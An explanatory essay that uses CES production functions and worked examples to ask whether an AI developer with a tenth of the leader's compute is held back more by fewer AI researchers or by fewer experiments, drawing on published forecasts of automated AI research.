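# Fewer AI researchers or fewer experiments: what slows an AI developer with less compute

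## What does an AI lab with less compute have less of, and how is that put into a formula?

Compute, short for computing power, is the processing that specialized chips supply to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The companies that build the most capable models spend billions of dollars a year on it, and some have far more of it than others. The company with the most is the leader, and a rival with a fraction of the leader's compute is a follower. Among five large developers at the end of 2025, the smallest had roughly a third of the compute of the largest, going by the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on the AI industry.)

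Research on new AI models requires labor, meaning the thinking and coding done by people or AI systems, and experiments, the test runs that show which ideas work. When people did all the labor, a shortage of chips limited only a lab's experiments. AI systems now do part of the labor, and they run on chips too, so a lab with fewer chips may have less labor as well as fewer experiments. Which shortage slows it down more depends largely on how easily labor can replace experiments. Economists and AI forecasters study this question with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs.

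The output here is software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms and data that get more capability out of the same compute. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, so each year a developer needs only a tenth as much training compute as the year before to reach a given level of capability. The 80% interval is twofold to fiftyfold.

### What a lab does with its chips

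The final training run, the long computation that produces the model a company releases, takes a small share of the money spent on compute for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that the final runs of its released models took 9.6% of that. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

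Most of the remainder goes to experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and models that the company trains but never releases. Some experiments are what labs call derisking runs, which Epoch AI counts separately from the final run they prepare for. Experiment compute is the computing power used for all of these test runs. Labs do so much testing because ideas behave differently at different scales. The *Gradient Updates* essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas help only at large scale. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, but such training matters a great deal for models the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

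AI labs also use compute for inference, which means running trained models, to serve their customers. This compute brings in revenue but isn't used for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference for its roughly one billion users. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

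The newest use of compute is running AI researchers inside the lab: copies of a trained model that write code, launch experiments and interpret the results. This is also inference, and it is what "inference compute" mainly refers to in the literature on AI research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) collect company figures showing that AI systems wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's R&D work with no more than broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. They also calculate that if AI matched expert researchers at about the running cost of today's systems, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at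 least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

How a lab would divide its chips in that situation is guesswork. In the *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading company uses 5–10% of its compute in 2027 to run AI researchers, 35% for their experiments and 20% for synthetic data. Companies keep the real split secret. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making developers report how they divide R&D spending among staff, experiments and running AI, because estimates of how fast AI research could go depend on that split.

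For the follower, the important thing is that labor now has a price in chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI system that can do everything a human researcher does, and write the lab's labor as

L = H + (A × K_inf) / c

H is the human staff, K_inf the inference compute, A the quality of the lab's algorithms, and c the compute it takes to run one AI researcher. Suppose two labs each employ 2,000 human researchers, and one can also run 200,000 AI researchers. The other has the same algorithms but half the compute, so it can run 100,000. The two labs had equal labor before AI could do research, but now one has 202,000 researchers and the other 102,000, a ratio of almost two to one. The smaller lab can also run only half as many experiments. It can move chips to AI researchers from experiments or from serving customers,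 but each chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. A follower with worse algorithms is even further behind, because a lower A means it can run fewer AI researchers on the same chips.

### Speedup and relative speed

A lab's speedup is how many times faster its software progress goes with AI researchers than with its human staff alone. Its relative speed is its rate of software progress divided by the leader's. Discussions of AI competition often confuse the two, but a lab with a large speedup can still progress more slowly than the leader.

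Suppose that with only human researchers, the leader's software improves by 10 units a year and the follower's by 6. With AI researchers, these rates rise to 50 and 24. The leader's speedup is 5 and the follower's is 4, so the follower's speed relative to the leader's falls from 0.6 to 0.48. In general, relative speed with AI researchers equals relative speed without them, times the follower's speedup, divided by the leader's speedup. If the two speedups are equal, the follower keeps its relative speed but falls behind faster than before, because the difference between the two rates grows by the same factor.

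Most published forecasts give speedups. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* has an "AI R&D progress multiplier" for each stage of AI ability, which is how much faster a lab progresses than it would with only human researchers. The multiplier is 250 for an AI system vastly better at AI research than the best human. The forecast's central estimate is that a human-only lab would take 95 years to get from that system to superintelligence (the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million), which becomes about four and a half months at 250 times the pace. The calculation doesn't cover how a second lab with fewer chips would fare.

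### The production function

The formula that most of this literature uses is the CES production function, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Economists use it to predict a country's output from its labor and physical capital. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research. In that version, Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is labor, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on compute.

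The formula is a kind of average. It raises both inputs to the power ρ, takes their weighted mean, and raises that mean to the power 1/ρ. If ρ is 1, the result is the ordinary weighted mean of K and L. As ρ falls, the result moves closer to the smaller input. Near ρ = 0 it is the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as ρ approaches minus infinity it approaches the smaller input. So ρ determines how much a shortage of one input holds a lab back when it has plenty of the other.

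Many economists express the same property as σ, the elasticity of substitution, where σ = 1/(1−ρ). When labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing firm raises its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a lab with σ = 2 would quadruple its compute per researcher, while a lab with σ = 0.5 would multiply it by about 1.4.

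In a lab with K = 1, L = 10 and α = 0.5, labor has grown tenfold and experiment compute has not changed.

With perfect complements (σ = 0), output equals the smaller of the two inputs, so Y stays at 1. The extra researchers have no experiments to run.

In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1, ρ = 0), the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α). Here Y is the square root of 10, about 3.2. Each further tenfold increase in labor multiplies output by 3.2 again, however little compute the lab has.

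If labor and compute are substitutes (σ above 1), output is higher still, with Y about 4.3 at σ = 2. The main difference is that labor can then produce output without any compute. With K = 0 and σ = 2, this lab would still reach Y = 2.5, while complements or Cobb-Douglas would give zero.

Much of the debate about AI research concerns values of σ between 0 and 1, where adding labor helps, but by less and less. The table gives the pace of progress for K = 1 and α = 0.5.

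| ρ | σ | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | Unlimited L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minus infinity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 31.6 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

### The ceiling

The last column follows from one step of algebra. If ρ is negative, L^ρ gets smaller as L gets larger (at ρ = −1 it is just 1/L). With unlimited labor the whole labor term vanishes, which leaves

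Y = (αK^ρ)^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ) × K

With K = 1 and α = 0.5, the ceiling is 2 at ρ = −1, about 6 at −0.4, 32 at −0.2 and about 1,000 at −0.1. Davidson reads these figures as maximum speeds, so at ρ = −0.4 a lab that keeps its present experiment compute could never go more than about six times as fast as it does now, however many AI researchers it ran and however clever they were. The ceiling is proportional to K, so halving experiment compute halves it. Labor likewise limits what unlimited compute could achieve, to (1−α)^(1/ρ) × L.

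A lab needs much less extra labor to get close to a low ceiling than to a high one. Reaching half the maximum speed takes 17 times the labor at ρ = −0.4, about 14,000 times at −0.2, and nearly 300 billion times at −0.1, so the ceiling of 1,000 at −0.1 has little practical relevance. The practical effect of ρ depends on how far labor might grow. Going from thousands of human researchers to the millions of AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' calculation is an increase of around a thousandfold, the fifth column of the table. Davidson argues that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference while labor is up to a thousand times the human contribution. That understates the difference, because once labor has grown a thousandfold, the pace is 10.4 at ρ = −0.2 and 31.6 at ρ = 0, a threefold gap.

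The same arithmetic can be used to check forecasts. The multiplier of 250 in the *Takeoff Forecast* would require 62,500 times the labor under Cobb-Douglas with α = 0.5. At ρ = −0.2, no amount of labor would produce it. Accepting the forecast therefore means either taking a position on ρ or rejecting the formula. The correct value of ρ is still disputed, and Whitfill and Wu's own two estimates of σ lie on opposite sides of 1.

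### What K = 1 and L = 1 stand for

Chips and researchers have no common unit, so the modeler measures K and L relative to a starting point. Usually K = 1 and L = 1 stand for the compute and labor a lab has today, and Y = 1 for its current pace of progress. At that point, 1% more experiment compute speeds up progress by α percent, and 1% more labor by (1−α) percent. Setting α = 0.5 therefore assumes that a 1% increase in either input would currently speed up progress by the same amount.

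The maximum speed depends heavily on α. With ρ held at −0.4, it is 20 times today's pace if α = 0.3, which means labor counts for more today, and 2.4 times if α = 0.7.

A commenter on the forum version of Davidson's essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, objected to calculating a ceiling this way. Imagine a world with today's compute and a single AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal person. An economist there could set compute and labor to K = L = 1, take ρ = −0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only a few times over. That is absurd, since today's labs already go much faster than Bob. The same reasoning fails for a company with a full staff whose only computer is a man with an abacus. The commenter concluded that the argument from the ceiling requires compute and labor to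 be in balance right now, which would be a remarkable coincidence because compute has grown so much faster than labor.

Davidson replied that the balance can be observed. Labs pay top researchers very high salaries, and researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input is useless at the margin. In Bob's world nobody would pay for another chip, because Bob could not use the ones he had. This argument seems right and rules out extreme values of α, but it hardly establishes 0.5. In a lab that spends its research money efficiently, α equals compute's share of research spending. Anthropic's 2025 expenses were about $9.7 billion, according to the figures Epoch AI used. Of that, $4.1 billion went to R&D compute and $2.9 billion to salaries and everything else apart from compute for customers. Even after a deduction for final training runs, these figures suggest an α somewhat above 0.5 and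 a ceiling lower than the table's.

AI already does some of the research, so a speedup over a lab's present pace differs from a speedup over its human-only pace. If AI has, say, doubled a lab's labor, then human-only labor is half of today's, or L = 0.5. At ρ = −0.4, a ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace then equals 8.2 times the human-only pace.

The result also depends on whose current inputs are set to K = L = 1. If they are the leader's, a follower with the same human staff and half the experiment compute has L = 1 and K = 0.5. At ρ = −0.4, the follower's human-only pace is 0.69 and its ceiling is 2.8, so its largest possible speedup is about 4, compared with 5.7 for the leader. Setting K = L = 1 separately for each lab, with α = 0.5 for both, would give both a maximum speedup of 5.7. That choice of units again confuses speedup with relative speed, so the result would not show which lab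 is ahead.

A modeler must also decide whether K counts raw computing power or the number of near-frontier experiments, which are test runs whose size is a sizable fraction of the largest training runs of the day. The second choice assumes that small tests reveal little about big models. Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments as the lab's research compute divided by the compute in its own training runs, times a factor for how well the lab can extrapolate from smaller tests. Better algorithms do not raise this number, because they make both kinds of compute more effective by the same factor. A follower may have as many near-frontier experiments as the leader when measured against its own smaller training runs, but when measured against the leader's, it has fewer in proportion to its compute.

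### Models that drop or split an input

Some forecasts, such as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), simplify by making software progress depend only on experiment compute, which amounts to setting α = 1. The paper describes this assumption as convenient, and as plausible if compute is the main bottleneck. Such a model assumes that a follower's AI researchers have no effect on its software progress.

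Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the opposite choice. The only compute in his model is inference compute for AI researchers, and he says explicitly that the model cannot show whether a lack of experiments would stop progress. The model also has a CES function, but it combines research tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can do. Its σ, 0.61 in the main calibration, therefore measures how well one research task substitutes for another, and putting it in the table above as the elasticity between labor and experiments would be a mistake.

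His model does help with the years before AI can do all the research. As long as some tasks still need people, a follower with a good human staff can keep up on those, so a compute shortage reduces its labor by a smaller percentage than its compute.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later model from the group behind *AI 2027*, splits labor into coding and research taste. Coding labor lets a lab carry out experiments faster. Research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, gets more out of each one. As coding becomes automated, further improvements in coding help less and less because experiment compute runs short, and any very fast acceleration usually has to come from taste. The two-input formula combines coding and taste into L, so a single ρ has to describe both.

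### Constant returns to scale and the parallelization penalty

The CES function has constant returns to scale, so multiplying both inputs by the same number multiplies output by that number. (Multiplying K and L by t puts a factor t^ρ in front of the bracket, and the outer power turns it back into t.) If a follower has half the leader's experiment compute and half its labor, its pace is therefore half the leader's, whatever the value of ρ. The elasticity of substitution affects the follower's relative pace only when the two labs have K and L in different proportions.

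Constant returns are a reasonable assumption for a factory, since a second identical factory makes as many goods as the first. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why research is different. Two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Extra researchers speed up research only if the lab can split the work into separate useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. Some obstacles are in the experiments themselves. Some steps have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a lab run more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment shorter. The other obstacles are in coordination, since a million AI researchers need plans that don't overlap and need to learn from each other's results.

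Modelers represent this with a parallelization penalty, usually an exponent λ between 0 and 1. Whitfill and Wu raise the whole CES output, Y, to the power λ, so the pace of progress is proportional to Y^λ. With λ = 0.7, doubling both inputs multiplies the pace by 1.6 instead of 2. The penalty also reduces a smaller lab's disadvantage, since a follower with half as much of each input progresses at 0.62 of the leader's speed instead of 0.5.

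A variant that came up in the forum discussion of Davidson's essay applies the penalty to labor alone, before combining it with compute. The two versions give different maximum speeds. With ρ = −0.4 and an exponent of 0.5, applying the penalty to everything lowers the maximum speed from 5.7 to 2.4. Applying it only to labor leaves the maximum at 5.7, but approaching it takes far more labor, since a hundredfold increase now does what a tenfold increase did before.

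The penalty may change as a lab grows. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an essay that compares imaginary companies with very different workforces, uses an exponent of about 0.7 for going from 800 to 4,000 employees and about 0.3 for going from 4,000 to 200,000. So the first increase, to five times the staff, gets 3.1 times as much done, and the second, to fifty times the staff, gets only 3.2 times as much done. These exponents are an author's judgment, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that the exponent falls as the workforce grows.

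Trammell thinks even a falling exponent overstates what large numbers of researchers can do. With any fixed λ above zero, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. He finds that implausible, because no number of engineers using today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. He proposes a limit, which he calls parallelization technology, on how much research effort a lab can use at once. Better ways of coordinating AI agents would raise it over time. He acknowledges that hardly anyone has studied how high the limit is now. If it were low enough to bind, the leader would reach it first, and at least part of its advantage in researchers would go unused.

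## If a lab has a tenth of the leader's compute, is it short of AI researchers or of experiments?

Once AI does the research, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute can run a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as many experiments, so it is short of both. Some labs have that little compute or less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI's advantage over them was even larger. To learn which shortage slows the smaller lab more, a modeler can raise each input to the leader's level in turn, holding the other fixed, and compare the speedups.

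### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative calculations with the CES formula and don't come from a published forecast. As in the earlier tables, α = 0.5. Both labs employ the same number of people (L = 1), but the leader has experiment compute of K = 1 and the follower has K = 0.1.

Then both labs switch to AI researchers. The leader's do 1,000 times the work of its human staff, roughly the ratio in Chan and colleagues' comparison of the AI researchers a lab could run with the people it employs. The follower runs an equally good model on a tenth of the chips, so its AI researchers do 100 times the work of its staff. Labor is now 1,000 for the leader and 100 for the follower. (Counting the people as well would add 1 to each figure, which makes no visible difference.)

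The example uses three values of σ. The lowest, 0.71 (ρ = −0.4), comes from an estimate for US manufacturing, according to Forethought's essay. The middle value, 1, is the Cobb-Douglas case. The highest, 2.58 (ρ = 0.61), is the larger of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates for AI companies.

| | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's pace, human staff only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leader's pace, AI researchers | 4.9 | 32 | 330 |
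| Follower's pace, human staff only | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Follower's pace, AI researchers | 0.49 | 3.2 | 33 |
| Leader's speedup | 4.9 | 32 | 330 |
| Follower's speedup | 2.0 | 10 | 72 |
| Follower's relative speed before | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Follower's relative speed after | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At σ = 0.71, before automation, the follower's K^ρ is 0.1^−0.4 = 2.51 and its L^ρ is 1. Their mean is 1.76, and raising that to the power 1/ρ = −2.5 gives a pace of 0.24. With 100 units of AI labor, L^ρ falls to 0.16, the mean falls to 1.34, and the pace rises to 0.49. The hundredfold increase in labor only doubles the follower's pace because the experiment term, K^ρ, stays at 2.51 and makes up most of the sum.

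With human researchers, the follower progresses faster than its share of compute would suggest, because it has as many people as the leader. The advantage is larger when labor can easily replace experiments. At σ = 2.58, the follower manages almost half the leader's pace with a tenth of the compute. When AI takes over the research, the follower's labor also depends on its chips, so it loses this advantage.

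Automation speeds up the follower's research most in the same case where the follower loses the most ground to the leader. At σ = 2.58, its research becomes 72 times faster than before, but its speed relative to the leader falls from 0.46 to 0.1. At σ = 0.71, its research only doubles in speed, and its relative speed falls from 0.24 to 0.1. With perfect complements (σ = 0), automation changes neither lab's speed. The follower was already at 0.1 with human staff because it never had enough experiments to keep them busy.

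### Why the follower always ends up at a tenth

The last row of the table follows from constant returns to scale. Write F(K, L) for the CES function. The follower's inputs are a tenth of the leader's, so

F(0.1, 100) = F(0.1 × 1, 0.1 × 1,000) = 0.1 × F(1, 1,000)

The right-hand side is a tenth of the leader's pace. This step doesn't depend on the values of σ and α or on the figure of 1,000. The answer would be the same with a million times the staff's work for the leader and 100,000 times for the follower.

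The same property shows that automation cannot raise the follower's relative speed. Before automation, that speed is F(0.1, 1). Removing nine-tenths of the follower's staff could not increase it, and would leave it at F(0.1, 0.1) = 0.1. The follower's relative speed with human staff is therefore at least 0.1, and it is higher unless the two inputs are perfect complements.

Changing research direction helps a follower catch up only if it has more labor per chip than the leader or finds a direction the leader has missed. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the AI Futures Model, co-author Eli Lifland points out that labs with vast amounts of labor can turn to research that needs more thinking and fewer experiments. The model leaves this out, which is one of his main reasons for expecting a faster takeoff than it predicts. Such a shift would make the follower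 faster. But if both labs have the same labor per chip and each research direction has constant returns, the follower gets a tenth of the leader's output in every direction. The same direction is then best for both labs, and the ratio is still a tenth.

### The swap test

The relative speed after automation is the same for every σ, so it can't show which input the follower is short of. The table therefore shows how many times faster the follower would go if it had the leader's amount of one input and kept its own amount of the other.

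| σ | With the leader's labor (L = 1,000) | With the leader's experiments (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1.1 | 8.1 |
| 0.87 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 9.8 | 1.07 |

At σ = 0.71, the follower is short of experiments. Ten times as many AI researchers would speed it up by about 10%, while ten times as many experiments would make it eight times faster. At σ = 2.58, it is short of AI researchers, and ten times as many experiments would speed it up by 7%. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, it is equally short of both. In every row, ten times as much of both would make the follower ten times faster, since it would then have exactly what the leader has.

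The row for σ = 0.87 corresponds to ρ = −0.15, which is the AI Futures Model's median estimate according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. That value is also within the range Davidson considers most likely, −0.2 to 0. So if labor has grown as much as in this example, a modest amount of complementarity is enough to make experiments the larger shortage by a factor of three.

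At ρ = −0.15 the result depends heavily on that growth. With only ten units of labor for each unit of experiments, instead of 1,000, a tenfold increase in labor would multiply the follower's pace by 2.4, and a tenfold increase in experiments would multiply it by 3.5. If labor and experiments are complements, experiments become scarcer as labor becomes more plentiful. If they are substitutes, adding labor matters more as labor grows, because labor then accounts for nearly all the progress.

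Both the leader and the smaller lab have 1,000 units of labor for each unit of experiment compute, so the same input limits both to the same degree. At σ = 0.71, 1% more experiments would speed up either lab by 0.94%, and 1% more labor by 0.06%.

### How much depends on α

The example sets α at 0.5, and the previous discussion of research spending suggested that the true value may be higher. The CES bracket is a sum of two terms, αK^ρ for experiments and (1−α)L^ρ for labor, and the follower gains more from the input whose term is larger. The two terms are equal when

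α/(1−α) = (L/K)^ρ

With L/K at 1,000, experiments are the larger shortage when α is above 0.06 at σ = 0.71, above 0.26 at σ = 0.87, above 0.5 at σ = 1, and above 0.986 at σ = 2.58. For any reasonable α, the larger shortage is experiments at σ = 0.71 and researchers at σ = 2.58. Near σ = 1, the answer depends on α, and modelers who agree on the Cobb-Douglas form disagree about its value.

METR's forecast gives labor 12% to 35% of the combined exponent and compute the rest. If the exponents sum to 1, ten times as much labor would multiply the follower's pace by 1.3 to 2.2, and ten times as much compute for experiments would multiply it by 4.5 to 7.6. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. With these exponents, the multipliers are 3.5 for labor and 2.8 for compute. The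 follower is therefore mainly short of experiments under METR's formula, and slightly shorter of labor than of experiments under Greenblatt's. METR describes its parameters as educated guesses, drawn from other forecasts and from asking around.

Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, also explains why METR chose Cobb-Douglas over the AI Futures Model's mild complementarity. Critics of Cobb-Douglas usually object that it implies unlimited progress from a fixed number of people with unlimited compute. Kwa doesn't find this so implausible, because a lab with infinite compute might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. He adds that the ratio of compute to labor changes by only a factor of 10 to 100 over the period he forecasts, too little for the choice to affect his dates much. That is a fair defense for a forecast of dates, but the choice does matter for the follower's shortage once labor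 has grown a thousandfold, because ρ = −0.15 and ρ = 0 then give quite different answers to the swap test.

### Does intuition favor labor?

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* presents a thought experiment similar to the labor half of the swap test. It describes a hypothetical lab with the same compute as today's labs but far fewer researchers, who also have less time. The essay suggests that if this lab would make much less progress, a lab with a very large number of automated researchers should make much more.

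This argument is persuasive, but it requires that adding researchers to today's staff speed up research about as much as cutting them slows it down. Under CES with σ = 0.71, the effects are unequal. For a lab with K = 1, cutting labor to a tenth makes research about four times slower, while raising it tenfold makes research only 2.4 times faster. The next tenfold increase adds a factor of 1.6, and the one after that 1.2. A person could therefore agree that the slow company would be hopeless and still deny that the fast one would be dramatically better. Under Cobb-Douglas, each tenfold change in labor speeds up or slows down research by a factor of 3.2.

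The CES reply depends on the assumption that compute and labor are roughly in balance today, which the commenter on Davidson's essay disputed. If labs are still well short of researchers, the follower would gain more from extra labor than the table suggests.

### What moves the follower away from a tenth

The constant ratio depends on several simplifications. The next table changes them one at a time and gives the follower's relative speed after automation.

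| Change to the example | σ = 0.71 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Parallelization penalty: labor raised to the power 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Human staff still count; the leader's AI does only as much work as they do | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Human staff still count; the leader's AI does ten times their work | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| The follower's model does half as much research per chip | 0.095 | 0.071 | 0.051 |
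| The follower trains models a tenth the size, and K counts near-frontier experiments | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

A lab with fewer chips runs fewer copies of its AI researchers, but each copy thinks as fast as the leader's. If each added copy contributes less than the one before (a parallelization penalty), the copies the follower lacks are the least useful ones. With an exponent of 0.5, the leader's 1,000 units of labor count as 31.6 effective units and the follower's 100 count as 10, so the follower has 32% of the leader's effective labor instead of 10%. Its relative speed then lies between 0.1, if labor and experiments are perfect complements, and 0.31, if they are perfect substitutes. The penalty therefore helps the follower more when research depends more on labor.

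The same penalty changes the results of the swap test. Under Cobb-Douglas, the leader's labor now multiplies the follower's pace by only 1.8, while the leader's experiments still multiply it by 3.2. At σ = 2.58, labor is still the larger shortage, but by a smaller margin, with the leader's labor multiplying the follower's pace by 3.0 and the leader's experiments by 1.3. Anyone who thinks a large workforce of AI agents would get in its own way therefore has reason to put more weight on experiments as the bottleneck, even without believing that labor and experiments are strong complements.

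If the penalty applies to all research effort, as in Whitfill and Wu's model, σ again drops out and the follower's relative speed is 0.1^λ, or 0.2 for λ = 0.7. METR's two exponents sum to between 0.8 and 1, so a lab with a tenth of both inputs would move at 0.10 to 0.16 of the leader's pace.

Human staff matter to the follower until AI researchers do far more work than they do. If people and AI are interchangeable, total labor is the staff plus the AI's work, L = H + (A × K_inf)/c, measured here in multiples of one lab's staff. When the leader's AI does as much work as its staff, the leader has L = 2 and the follower, with a tenth of the compute, has L = 1.1, which is still more than half as much. When the leader's AI does ten times the staff's work, the figures are 11 and 2. Most of the drop in the follower's relative speed has happened by then, long before labor reaches a thousand times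 the staff.

If some tasks can be done only by people, the follower's human staff keep it from running short of research labor for longer. In METR's model, extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. Human researchers work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and AI does the rest fast enough that they never cause delays. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the staff concentrate on the remaining 10%, and the lab has the equivalent of ten times its former labor. This result doesn't depend on how many chips the lab spends on AI researchers.

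A follower with an equally good model and the same staff then has as much labor as the leader. It is short only of experiments, and its speed relative to the leader's is 0.1 raised to compute's exponent. Under METR's ranges, that exponent is between 0.52 and 0.88, so the follower moves at 13% to 30% of the leader's speed.

People still did some essential research tasks in late 2026. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent leading models achieved 15% of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of chip time. The results are early and cover only one comparison method, but inventing training methods is the kind of task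 that would keep a follower's human staff valuable, and the follower would then be short mainly of experiments.

A follower may also have a less capable AI than the leader. If its model does half as much research per chip, its labor falls from 100 to 50. At σ = 0.71 this scarcely matters, because labor wasn't what limited the follower, but at σ = 2.58 it halves the follower's relative speed.

In METR's model, having less compute also slows a developer by weakening its AI. The share of tasks that AI can do rises with the compute behind the developer's best model, multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If the leader's AI can do 99% of research tasks, then a follower with the same software and a tenth of the compute has AI that can do between 95.5% and 98.3%, under METR's range for how fast automation responds to capability. The follower's staff then have to cover 1.7 to 4.5 times as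 many tasks as the leader's, which reduces its effective labor by the same factor. With METR's parameters at the middle of their ranges, this lowers the follower's relative speed from 0.20 to 0.17.

A lab that is behind also has an advantage, because ideas get harder to find as software improves. In METR's equation, the growth rate of software efficiency is research effort divided by current efficiency raised to the power β, with β between 0.3 and 1. If a follower's software is half as efficient as the leader's, it therefore improves 1.2 to 2 times as fast for the same effort. This helps the follower catch up, but can't by itself put it ahead.

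**Smaller models.** The last row of the table counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Measured against its own smaller training runs, the follower has as many of these as the leader, so both labs have K = 1 and only labor differs. At σ = 0.71 the follower reaches 81% of the leader's pace. With perfect complements it would keep up entirely, and Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate of σ, −0.10, is statistically indistinguishable from that case. (A negative σ is impossible in the model.)

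This helps a follower only if what it learns from small models is as useful as what the leader learns from large ones. Taken literally, the near-frontier version implies that a lab with a handful of chips could improve its algorithms as quickly as the leader by training tiny models, which seems clearly wrong. That version was designed to describe how a lab's needs change as its own models grow, and it is a poor guide for comparing labs whose models differ greatly in size. Even if the follower's software did keep up, its models would still be trained with a tenth of the leader's compute.

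### The best split of compute

So far each lab's labor and number of experiments have been fixed, but in reality a lab can move chips between the two. Suppose a unit of compute provides either one unit of experiments or *a* units of labor. The example fits *a* = 1,000, with the leader splitting two units of compute evenly and the follower splitting 0.2 units evenly.

Moving a little compute from experiments to AI researchers costs the lab an amount proportional to αK^(ρ−1) and gains it an amount proportional to a(1−α)L^(ρ−1). At the best split these are equal, since otherwise the lab could do better by moving more compute one way or the other. Rearranging gives

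L/K = (a(1−α)/α)^σ

If s is the share of compute that goes to AI researchers, then L/K is also a × s/(1−s), and so

s/(1−s) = ((1−α)/α)^σ × a^(σ−1)

With α = 0.5 the first factor is 1, so the answer depends only on *a* and σ. At *a* = 1,000, the best share for AI researchers is 12% at σ = 0.71, 50% at σ = 1, and over 99.9% at σ = 2.58. If AI researchers became another thousand times cheaper, raising *a* to a million, the share at σ = 0.71 would fall to 2%. When researchers and experiments are complements, a lab responds to cheaper researchers by buying more experiments for them to work on.

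Neither lab knows σ, and a lab that misjudges it can waste much of its compute on the wrong split. At σ = 0.71, the leader in the example moves at 4.9 with an even split and would move at 7.2 with 12% of its compute on AI researchers. At σ = 2.58, it would almost double its pace by giving up nearly all its experiments.

In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading company gives AI researchers 12–22% of the compute it spends on them and on experiments combined. Under the formula, with *a* = 1,000 and α = 0.5, that split would be optimal for σ between 0.72 and 0.82. This is only a rough guide to what the forecast assumes, since nothing shows that its company splits compute optimally, but the allocation fits a lab that is short of experiments.

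The formula for s doesn't include total compute, so the follower's best split is the same as the leader's. If both labs choose it, the follower again has a tenth of the leader's amount of each input and goes a tenth as fast.

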